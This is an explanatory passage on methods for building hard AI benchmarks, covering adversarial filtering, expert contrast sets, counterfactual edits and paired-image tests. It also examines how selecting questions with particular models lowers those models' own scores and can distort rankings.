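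Le Bras and colleagues first checked AFLite on artificial data with a known cue. They placed points in concentric circles, labelled each point by its circle and gave 75% of the points an extra feature that helped predict the label. A linear classifier can't separate concentric circles, but in the clearest of four versions it still scored 83.5% by using the extra feature. After filtering, it scored 50.7%, about chance. The score of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite had removed most of the benefit of the cue, and the circles could still be separated without it.

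After AFLite filtered SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Filtering also shrank the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, but RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000, so the loss of data explains only about four points of the drop. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each pair fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Because the task requires both sentences, many of the cues that AFLite removed were probably accidental.

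Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Some of the removed pairs have giveaways, such as a second sentence about a woman "preparing to sleep on a treadmill" or a cat that is "not catching a treat". In another removed pair, the first sentence describes a man smiling behind a food stand and the second is "A man smiles." That pair is easy but has no such giveaway. AFLite measures only how predictable an item is, so it may discard easy examples along with flawed ones, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the drop in human accuracy may also come from items whose labels people disagree about.

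### Replacing the wrong options

In a multiple-choice test, builders can keep the question and replace the wrong options that a model can detect. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) did this for 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. In one question, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. In the correct ending, she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in a false one, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

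The correct endings came from real video captions. For each question, a language model wrote 1,023 false endings, and a program chose among them. In each round, the program split the questions at random, trained a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones, and tested it on the other 20%. A false ending was too easy if the classifier rated it below the real one, and the program replaced up to two easy endings per question with others that the classifier rated higher. Over many rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then rejected gibberish and false endings that seemed better than the real one.

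People scored 88% on SWAG, and the best models at the time scored below 60%. BERT soon reached 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how. BERT still scored 74.8% when it was trained and tested on the endings alone, without the preceding captions, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also scrambled. It was mostly recognising the style of the generated text. The classifiers in the original filter had also looked for stylistic cues, but BERT could detect ones they had missed.

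A stronger filter alone would not have made the test hard for BERT. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy on endings from the original generator never fell below about 75%. The generator's style was so recognisable that the pool had too few convincing false endings. With endings from GPT, a better language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

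HellaSwag therefore used BERT as the filter and GPT as the generator, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. People scored 95.6% on the finished test, while the best model, BERT, scored 47.3%. ESIM+ELMo, which was not used in the filtering, had scored 59% on SWAG but scored only 33.3% on HellaSwag. The strength of the filter still mattered. When Zellers and colleagues filtered the WikiHow questions with a smaller version of BERT, the larger version scored 63% on the resulting questions.

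### Photographs that classifiers get wrong

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a harder test for 200 of these classes. They downloaded photographs that users had tagged on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ten crops of each. They deleted a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

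Common mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, would have dominated the test, so the researchers allowed each type of confusion at most 15 times. Graduate students then picked clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the classifiers left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions cut these to 1,452, and the students chose 80. The full test has 7,500 unaltered photographs.

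| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152, a larger version | 6.1% |
| DeiT-small, which has a different design | 19.0% |
| DeiT-base, a larger version | 28.2% |

None of these classifiers were used for the filtering. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, classifiers usually score at least 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A. The low scores clearly reflect weaknesses shared by many classifiers of the period, not just quirks of the two used for filtering. DeiT may have done better because it is a better classifier, or because its mistakes are less similar to ResNet's.

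### What filtering saves, and what it cannot find

Filtering takes less human effort than live writing because computers do most of the repetitive work. The four models used to filter KMMMU produced 182,781 answers, and nobody had to write a new question. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 business experts to write 413 questions and revise each one until a model did badly enough on it. This took about 30 attempts per question, or roughly 12,000 in all.

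Filtering also avoids some habits of people who write against a model. Writers who don't see the model's answers can't find one trick that works and reuse it in a hundred questions. The original writers' habits remain unless the filter happens to remove them, and generated text can have an even more recognisable style, as it did in SWAG.

A filter can only keep what is already in the pool, and this is its main limitation. If a collection of film reviews contains no irony, filtering it will never show that a classifier misreads irony, but a person writing examples to fool the classifier might try it. Hendrycks and colleagues collected new photographs because ImageNet's own test set was so small that, for some classes, no photographs would have survived even the first round of filtering.

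A recent programming benchmark has the same limit. Leading models solve about 99% of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Its builders used model failures and expert checks to select a "Hard" set of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Astra solved 46 of the hard tasks and Gemini solved 30, but they solved the same number of the other 591. The 16-task difference is therefore 2.5 percentage points on the full set and 31 on the hard set. Filtering made the difference easier to see and measurable with fewer tasks, but it added no evidence about which system is better. The hard set still could not separate the top four systems, and the builders say that doing so would take harder tasks than the public pool contains.

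### When the filter is too strong

If builders keep filtering with stronger models, every model can end up scoring close to chance, which makes the test as useless for ranking models as a saturated one. On 1,000 four-option questions, a model that guesses scores 25% on average, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so two guessing models could easily score two points apart.

Many tasks in a hard test set may not help to compare models. BigCodeBench-Hard consists of 148 difficult tasks from the 1,140 in the programming benchmark BigCodeBench. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) used this set because models were already close to perfect on the easier tasks. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) tested six models on it and found 76 tasks that every model failed and 14 that every model solved. Only the other 58 tasks helped to distinguish the models, whose overall failure rates were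 all between 68% and 77%. The 76 tasks may become useful as models improve, if they are solvable.

Model scores alone can't show whether a question is hard or flawed. Right after filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on HellaSwag's video questions, almost exactly chance, but people scored only 60% because many of the false endings were plausible. Zellers and colleagues had crowd workers identify these endings, replaced them, and kept the 25,000 questions on which the workers agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT's rose to 51.7% on the finished test, because much of the original difficulty had come from bad questions.

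Other builders therefore check the questions that no model solves. *LIME* (2024), a test for models that process images, removed questions that at least six of ten models solved. GPT-4V then reviewed the questions that none solved, and people checked the ones it approved.

*ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) tests whether models can recognise the same building in photographs, floor plans and other drawings. A program generated 2,200 four-option questions, and the researchers kept the 1,013 that at most two of four screening models answered correctly. Two people then reviewed each of these questions and rejected any that either of them considered unsolvable.

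| Screening models that were right | Questions before review | Questions in the final test | Share kept | Accuracy of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 33 | 22% | 28.7% |
| One of four | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41.4% |
| Two of four | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59.0% |

Questions that more of the screening models had missed were less likely to survive the review. The researchers also rejected some questions to balance the question types, but the pattern suggests that the questions that looked hardest were more often faulty. The last column shows that the surviving questions were also hard for models not used in the selection.

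Some of the difficulty disappeared when the screening models answered the questions again. In the original screening, the four models gave a total of 565 correct answers on the 354 questions in the final test. In the later evaluation, only three of them, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pixtral Large, gave a total of 645. A change in the testing set-up could explain this, but so could luck. A filter based on a single attempt will keep a question as hard if a model that sometimes solves it happens to fail on that attempt. Chou and colleagues' ten attempts per problem guard against the opposite error, in which a lucky success removes a problem that the model usually fails.

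## Small edits that change the right answer

Live writing and filtering both use a model to choose which items enter the test. An expert can reveal a misplaced decision boundary without using a model to choose items, by making the smallest edit to an ordinary test item that changes its correct answer. In a film review, for example, the expert might change "bad" to "not bad at all". A model that gives the same answer to both versions must be wrong on at least one.

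Gardner and colleagues call a group of such edits to one test item a contrast set. These edits are almost the reverse of computed perturbations, which change the model's answer but not the right one. One contrast set starts with two photographs and the true statement that one of them shows two similarly coloured chow dogs face to face. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three" or "similarly" to "differently" makes the statement false. Replacing a photograph instead also makes it false.

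### Scoring a whole set

Researchers can score the edited items one by one, but Gardner and colleagues also report consistency:

consistency = sets in which the model gets every member right, including the original ÷ all sets

Suppose each set has four members, the original and three edits, and a model is 90% accurate on the originals and on each group of edits. Over 100 sets, it makes 10 mistakes in each of the four groups, or 40 in all. If every mistake falls in a different set, 40 sets contain a mistake and consistency, the share of sets with no mistakes, is 60%. If the mistakes all fall in the same 10 sets, consistency is 90%. If they are independent, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A low consistency score can therefore come from ordinary errors adding up, and larger sets tend to score lower.

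Consistency in this sense requires correct answers, so it differs from stability. A model that never changes its answer is stable, but it fails a contrast set because the edits change the right answer. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) describes a model for reading chest X-rays that changed its answer in only 1.5% of cases when the researchers reworded the question. The paper classed 98.5% of the model's cases as dangerous because the stable answers did not depend on the image.

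### Ten benchmarks edited by experts

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing benchmarks. The editors were researchers who knew each benchmark well, and in most cases they had built it. They listed the skills the benchmark was meant to test, then edited items from its test set to target those skills. They edited without consulting models, because an editor who sees a model's answers tends to target that model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes. At that rate, 1,000 edits take about 17 to 50 hours.

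They then tested a model at or near the best of the time on each benchmark. Scores fell on all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Six of them show the range:

| Task and benchmark | Edits per set | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 1.0 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does an argument support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 1.0 | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
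| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 4.8 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Questions about numbers and events in a passage (DROP, scored by F1) | 1.5 | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 2.1 | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? (UD English) | 1.0 | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The film-review result says more than the ten-point drop suggests. BERT's error rates on the original and edited reviews were 6.2% and 15.8%, which add up to 22.0%. Its consistency of 77.8% is about as low as those rates allow, so it can hardly ever have misjudged both versions of a review. With only two labels, getting exactly one version right means giving both versions the same label. In nearly every failure, then, BERT did not react to the edit. (This assumes that its accuracy on the whole test set also holds for the reviews that the editors chose.)

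BoolQ shows the opposite pattern. If errors were independent, a model with those accuracies would answer every version of a question correctly in only about 17% of sets, but RoBERTa did so in 59% because its mistakes were concentrated in certain sets.

The clearest failure was in parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". An editor changed the phrase to "with great urgency", which belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but got both versions right only 17.3% of the time. It mostly attached the phrase to the same word regardless of what followed "with". Gardner and colleagues doubt that a conventional test would ever find this problem, because any particular three-word combination, such as "demanded talks with", is rare.

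Labelling each edit by the skill it targets also helps to locate a model's weakness. In DROP, the original question writers usually asked about events in the order the passage described them. The model's F1 was 47.3% when editors changed that order, compared with 67.5% when they added a reasoning step.

Edited items could be harder or less clear than the originals, so Gardner and colleagues took four of the tests themselves, with nobody answering items they had edited. On film reviews, their scores fell by 0.4 points and the models' scores by 9.6. The drops for people and models were 1.2 and 4.6 points on arguments, 3.0 and 15.2 on a test of reasoning about cause and effect, and 6.8 and 15.1 on Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a passage refers to. Difficulty for people explains little of the models' drop on film reviews but might explain almost half of it on Quoref. These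 differences are rough because the human samples could be as small as 100 items.

### Edits by paid workers and analysts

A year earlier, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had paid Mechanical Turk workers to make similar edits for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They mainly wanted better training data, but they also used the edited text as a test. Each worker received a film review and rewrote it to fit the opposite label, keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made praise sarcastic by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents for it.

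| Classifier and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, 1,707 original reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear classifier, 1,707 edited reviews | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| BERT, 1,707 original reviews | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT, 19,000 original reviews | 93.2% | 88.3% |

A linear classifier trained on the edited reviews did very well on them and poorly on the originals, so the edited reviews weren't harder in general. The linear classifiers trained on the originals had learned to associate words such as "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Workers left these words in place when they reversed the verdict, so the same words now appeared in reviews with the opposite verdict. BERT relied much less on such cues and lost only about five points.

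Kaushik and colleagues also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, where the answer should depend on both sentences. A classifier that used only the second sentence scored 69.0% on the original pairs. When workers rewrote the first sentence to change the label, it scored 15.4%, less than half the score from always choosing the most common label. The second sentence hadn't changed, so the classifier gave the same answers as before, and every answer that had been right was now wrong. BERT used both sentences and had trained on the full 500,000 pairs, but its accuracy still fell from 90.4% to 54.3%.

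Edits can also be combined with live writing. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) did this in its hate speech rounds on Dynabench. In the second, third and fourth rounds, analysts wrote half the entries by editing other entries to reverse the label. They made these roughly 15,000 edits without seeing the model's answers. They had to keep the text realistic, make it clearly fit the new label, vary their edits and change as little as those aims allowed. An analyst might negate an attack, quote it to criticise it, or redirect it from black people to the local council.

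Another analyst checked each edit, and an expert reviewed any that the checker questioned. Vidgen and colleagues later found 18 edits that had not changed the label, about one in 800. They don't report the model's error rates on edits and other entries separately, so their results don't show which were harder for it. The edits make up more than a third of the 41,255 hate speech examples on Dynabench, which means many of those examples were not attempts to fool a live model.

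### Photographs that give one question two answers

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images, but with pairs of real photographs instead of edits. CLIP and BLIP-2 are models that match images with text, and the benchmark's builders looked for pairs of photographs whose captions these models swapped. ChatGPT then read the two captions and wrote questions with a different answer for each photograph. Two people checked each answer, and the builders kept it only if both agreed.

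Each NaturalBench item combines two photographs with two questions, so a model gives four answers. Each yes-or-no question has the answer "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer for both, so it cannot get all four right. Many older tests lack this protection. One included the question "Is there a black giraffe in the image?", which a model can usually answer from general knowledge. The builders trained GPT-3.5 on questions and answers without images, and it scored well above chance on six popular tests but not on NaturalBench.

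| | Single answers right | All four right | All four right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The gap between people and o3 is 11 points on single answers and 37 on complete sets. The last column, which is calculated from the single-answer scores, suggests that the gap widens mostly because errors compound across a set. GPT-4o did worse on complete sets than compounding predicts, partly because it tended to repeat an answer.

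To examine that habit further, the builders compared the probabilities GPT-4o gave to each answer and forced it to answer each question differently for the two photographs. The share of questions it got right for both photographs rose from 65.0% to 94.0%. Some of that gain is automatic, since the same rule would raise a random guesser's score from 25% to 50%. Still, GPT-4o usually rated "yes" as more likely for the right photograph, even though it often answered "yes" to both. Ordinary users can't apply this correction because they don't know in advance that two images need different answers.

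### Newer models on paired tests

Recent models do much better at changing their answers when an edit changes the right one, but they vary widely. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 687 pairs of images. A program drew 515 of the pairs from templates and calculated both answers. For the other 172, an image generator edited pictures from a mathematics test, for example by changing a weight from 8 kg to 4 kg. People checked the pairs before release.

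| Model | Single images right | Both images right | Same answer to both, when at least one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 23.3% | 50.6% |

In these figures, when GPT-4o solved only one image of a pair, it had repeated its answer about three quarters of the time. The three newer models did so in roughly 40% to 55% of such cases. In the rest, they changed their answer but gave a wrong one.

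Zhu and colleagues also made edits of the same size to irrelevant parts of some images, because a model can change its answer without noticing the right detail. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 81% and 40%, so instability may explain many of its changes.

The scores probably understate what some of these models can do. Zhu and colleagues instructed the models not to write out their reasoning and ran most of them at low effort. They also dropped pairs with "ceiling behavior", presumably those that were too easy for the models, and they give no human scores for comparison.

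The form of the question can matter as much as the image. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests models on images that conflict with common sense and on ordinary images that agree with it. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 scored 63.7% on the conflicting images and 93.3% on the ordinary ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.3% and 87.7%. Gemini seemed to have no bias towards the expected answer on these questions, but on multiple-choice questions it scored lower on the conflicting images (81.7%) than on the ordinary ones (89.0%).

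Language models have a similar weakness with altered puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that eleven leading models often repeated memorized reasoning after researchers slightly changed a familiar puzzle. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, responded to how a problem looked instead of what it required. None of the nine used extended reasoning, so the result may not hold when they do.

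Some builders now also use models to do the editing. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026), one model planned each change to an image, another made it and a third checked that the answer had changed. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, answered correctly for both images in 47.6% of the 594 test pairs, while DeepSeek-V4.1, which is over a hundred times larger, did so in only about 43%. DeepSeek may be weak at this task, but the checking model may also have let faulty pairs through. Gardner and colleagues had warned that automatic editing usually requires a model that can already do the task.

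### Limits of small edits

Every contrast set depends on what its editor thinks matters. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers and compared the places where they had replaced or inserted words. On average, the two workers' edits overlapped at 25.5% of the places that either had changed, and at 16.2% for the longest reviews. A classifier might therefore label only one of the two edited versions correctly.

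Keeping edits as small as possible can also make them repetitive. Howard, Singer and colleagues argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) that minimal edits produce "simplistic changes", and they prefer looser rewrites with more varied language. The problem is greater when a program makes the edits. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) swaps single words from a small fixed list, so it can't test contradictions that depend on a whole sentence. Edited text may also be recognisable. BERT could tell Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

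Contrast sets also stay close to existing items. An editor can add sarcasm to a long film review, but editing a set of long reviews will not yield typical one-line reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept this limit because they want to test more thoroughly what the benchmark was originally meant to measure, and they advise editors not to introduce new kinds of challenge.

A perfect score on a contrast set proves little, even about inputs close to the original items, because no editor can write every possible variation. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. A failure shows that the model makes an error close to one item, but not how often such items come up in ordinary use.

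## How a test can be unfair to the models used to build it

Builders who filter questions or have people write them against a live model collect the mistakes of particular models, unlike experts who make contrast sets. It is therefore unfair to compare those models' scores on the finished test with the scores of models that weren't used to build it.

### Two equally good models

Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 100 that both get wrong. Both are 80% accurate. If a builder keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B, which got 100 of them right, scores 50%. If the builder keeps only the questions that B got wrong, the scores are reversed, so which model looks better depends only on which one was used as the filter.

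Adding two more models shows how large this effect can be. Model C is weaker than A and B, and its mistakes are unrelated to A's. Model D is as good as A and closely related to it, so the two make mostly the same mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | Failures shared with A | Score on the 200 questions that A failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| B | 80% | 100 | 50% |
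| C (weaker, unrelated mistakes) | 70% | 60 | 70% |
| D (closely related to A) | 80% | 180 | 10% |

The weakest model ranks first because this test contains only questions that model A got wrong. A model's score depends only on how many of those questions it also gets wrong, so its other mistakes don't count.

A's answers may also vary from run to run. Suppose A always fails 100 of the 1,000 questions and has an even chance of failing each of 200 others. On average it fails 200 questions per run, as before. The filter keeps the 100 that A always fails and about 100 others that it got wrong on that run. If the builder runs A again on these 200 questions, it gets about half of the second 100 right and scores about 25%.

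A has not improved between the two runs. The filter had selected the questions on which A was unlucky, and that bad luck did not repeat. The filter did not use B's answers, so B's expected score is still 50%. Half of the original 50-point gap came from scoring A on the same answers the builder had used to choose the questions.

This is why models used to build a test usually score above zero when the test is released, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. The builder can reduce the effect by keeping a question only if A fails it four times in a row. About 12 or 13 of the 200 coin-flip questions would then get through, and A would score about 6% on a rerun. But the test would consist almost entirely of questions A consistently gets wrong, which would make it even less suitable for comparing A with B.

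### The same effects in real tests

A model's answers can also change when its developers retrain it. For one part of AdversarialQA, Bartolo and colleagues kept only questions that their copy of BERT got wrong, which means that this copy never gave the exact reference answer. They then retrained BERT ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the training examples. On average, the new copies gave the exact answer to 19.7% of the questions. As in the coin-flip example, a new copy would get about this score if it had an even chance on about 40% of the questions and no chance on the rest. Much of the original copy's failure was therefore due to chance in one training run.

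The scores on Adversarial NLI show both this effect and a change in ranking. Nie and colleagues report these results for versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on the same two ordinary datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI:

| | SNLI (ordinary test) | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
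| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa does better than BERT on ordinary questions and much better on the round written against BERT, but worse on the two rounds written against RoBERTa. The 3.5-point gap in round 2 could be due to chance, but the 6.7-point gap in round 3 is unlikely to be, since that round has 1,200 questions.

This RoBERTa was not one of the copies that the writers had tried to fool. Those copies, which had extra training data, scored 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3. The copies had taken turns, so none was certain to fail every question, but both scores are well below the 33% that a model would get by guessing among three equally common labels. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses of RoBERTa models in general rather than of one copy.

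*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) adds that these models were confident in their mistakes. On round 2, the RoBERTa models used to collect it gave the correct label an average probability of about 0.2. The entropy of their predictions, a measure of uncertainty, averaged less than 0.3, compared with 1.58 for a model that assigns all three labels equal probability. Most of their errors were therefore not near-ties that a small change could have reversed.

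Kiela and colleagues thought that dependence on the model used to build the test was not necessarily a big problem yet, because results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models. That is reasonable for rounds 2 and 3, where the two models in the table are only a few points apart, although that gap was enough to put the weaker model ahead.

### Eighteen models as filters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this problem on a larger scale in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. With AFLite, they made 18 filtered versions of each test set, each using a different language model, and scored all 18 models on every version.

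Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite so that its simple classifiers learned only from training data. They also trained the models they scored separately from the ones they used as filters, so no model was tested on a set built from its own answers. If a model did especially badly when a separately trained copy of it was the filter, the cause had to be something the copies shared. The main thing they share is the pretrained base, a model trained on large amounts of general text that developers then train further for a particular task.

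Filtering made the tests harder for all kinds of models, and stronger filters generally made them harder still. On the full MultiNLI test set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. The two multiple-choice sets stayed easier, and most models scored well above chance on them even after the strongest filters.

The weakest models were a partial exception, because they did slightly better on sets filtered by strong models than on sets filtered by weak ones. One explanation from Phang and colleagues is that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. Filtering with a weak model keeps the questions on which the shortcuts fail, and other weak models then get those questions wrong too. A strong model answers many of these questions correctly, so filtering with it removes them.

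The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Strong filters scrambled the order on MultiNLI and SNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to score higher than weaker ones, though the order was not consistent.

Some of this change in ranking is probably noise. After the strongest filters, the MultiNLI and SNLI scores all lay between roughly 35% and 45%. If 18 models are spread evenly over ten points, each is about 0.6 points from the next, or six questions in a thousand. The original ranking was not very reliable either. Before filtering, the top five models on SNLI were within half a point of each other. The top five on Cosmos QA covered nine points, so it is not surprising that the order held up better there.

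When a model had the same pretrained base as the filter, it nearly always fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The only models that did not fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom. Noise can't explain this, because random changes would have moved some models up.

Phang and colleagues also tested the models on questions that people had written against a live model. On round 1 of Adversarial NLI, about half of the models scored around chance and the stronger ones did significantly better. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored around chance, a few large DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large, which the questions had been written against, scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, almost all models had an F1 above 20%, and scores were generally lower on the questions written against stronger models. Scores again seemed to drop more for the models the questions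 were written against than for others.

That evidence is more limited than the evidence on filtering. Only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had also been in-the-loop models, and Phang and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from them. Still, it is plausible to expect the same problem. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that writers may focus on a few of a model's properties and so "overfit" their questions to it.

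In a later version of the paper, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third way of making hard tests, a program called TextFooler that alters the wording of existing examples. Rankings could be unstable with this method too. All the models in the original study were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most could only choose a label or an answer, not write text. The experiments show that the problem exists, but they don't measure how large it is for the models people use now.

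### What one vote on a panel costs

When a panel of models is used to choose the questions, one model's failure is not enough to keep a question. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, worked out how a model's part in that choice still affects its own score.

Suppose a test is built with a panel of four models, including model A, and a question stays if fewer than two of them solve it. If none of the other three solves the question, it stays whatever A's result, and if two or three solve it, it is dropped. A's result matters only when exactly one of the others solves the question, which then stays only if A fails it.

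If an outside model, U, replaces A, the two panels can differ only on questions where A's seat has the deciding vote and A and U gave different results. Putting A back adds questions that A failed and removes questions that A solved. A's own vote therefore cannot raise its score, whatever the panel's size or threshold.

Li's formula gives the exact loss:

loss = (e × a + l × (1 − a)) ÷ n

Here a is A's accuracy on the set built with U on the panel, e is the number of questions that enter when A replaces U, l is the number that leave, and n is the number of questions in the set built with A. Suppose A solves 40 of 100 questions in the set built with U. Replacing U with A adds five questions that A fails and removes five that it solves. A's score drops from 40% to 35%, and the formula gives the same drop, (5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6) ÷ 100 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

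None of the terms can be negative, so the loss can't be either. But the proof only holds if the same answers are used for voting and scoring. If the builders run A again, its new answers may differ, and the loss could be negative.

Li measured this loss by drawing 100 random panels of each size from archived results for BigCodeBench and MMLU, using the filtering rules that builders of real benchmarks had published. On BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 percentage points in a panel of eight and 0.39 points in a panel of 96. On MMLU, it lost 6.48 points in a panel of eight and 1.03 points in a panel of 64.

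Doubling the size of the panel roughly halved the loss on BigCodeBench, but on MMLU the loss fell more slowly. Adding models may help only so much, partly because a large random panel tends to include several models from the same line, such as different versions of Llama-2. When Li replaced a member of a 64-model panel along with all the other models from its line, the MMLU loss was about 1.7 points instead of 1.03.

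### Answers and models that never voted

BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, one with a detailed description of the required code and one with a shorter instruction, so Li could choose tasks using a model's answers in one format and score its answers in the other. When tasks were chosen by a vote based on eight models' answers to the detailed descriptions, those models lost 4.05 points on the same answers and 1.24 points on their answers to the shorter instructions.

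Across panels of 4 to 64 models, 31% to 34% of the loss carried over to the other format. The rest seems to have come from the particular answers counted as votes, much as half of A's deficit in the coin-flip example disappeared on a rerun. The comparison is not exact, because Li changed the prompt instead of repeating it, but it suggests that scoring fresh answers would remove much but not all of the penalty.

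The effect also extended to models that had never voted. Li compared panels of eight in which four members came from the same line with panels in which only one did. Other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80) on the questions chosen by the concentrated panels, relative to unrelated models of similar ability. Li found a clear disadvantage in six of the seven lines tested, but not for Mistral. Li could test panels of 16 only for Qwen, and found no clear disadvantage.

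An effect of 0.66 points is below the one-point threshold Li set in advance for a material difference. It would rarely matter when two models are ten points apart, but it could matter when their scores are close. It is also much smaller than the drop of several places that Phang and colleagues found. They filtered with a single model, so its weaknesses had far more influence on which questions stayed.

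### The questions that MMLU-Pro kept

Random panels can show how the mechanism works, but builders choose their panels deliberately, so Li also looked at MMLU-Pro. Its builders removed questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly. Four of the models were from the Llama-2 family, two were versions of Yi-6B, and the others were Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

This gave the Llama-2 models unusual influence. If all four failed a question, at most four models could solve it, so it stayed in the test. The other four models could also keep a question by all failing it, but they came from three model lines and were probably less likely to fail together.

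Li matched question text and found 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions in MMLU-Pro. Archived results were available for five of the eight panel models. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, these five did 1.68 points worse than outside models of similar overall accuracy (95% interval 1.39 to 1.97). To check whether such a gap was unusual, Li calculated the same figure for 53,130 groups of five outside models, and none had a gap as large.

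The loss varied widely between the five models. It was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b, 2.02 for Llama-2-7b and about one point each for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, while Yi-6B did 1.06 points better than its comparison group. In a separate analysis using MMLU-Pro's own versions of the questions, which have up to ten options, the average loss was similar, at 1.57 points. But this time 687 of 5,005 groups of outside models (14%) had a gap at least as large, so the second result is much weaker evidence.

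Li then checked whether the kept questions ranked models differently from the full set. The five panel models and 70 outside models form 2,775 pairs. In 261 of them, the model that scored higher on the full set scored lower on the kept questions. With random subsets of the same size, this happened in only 16 to 39 pairs.

Most of these changes probably mean little, because the kept questions were so hard that many of the weaker models scored about 25%, as they would by guessing. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range of 1 to 8 for random subsets. The filter seems to have changed the ranking little among models strong enough to be worth comparing.

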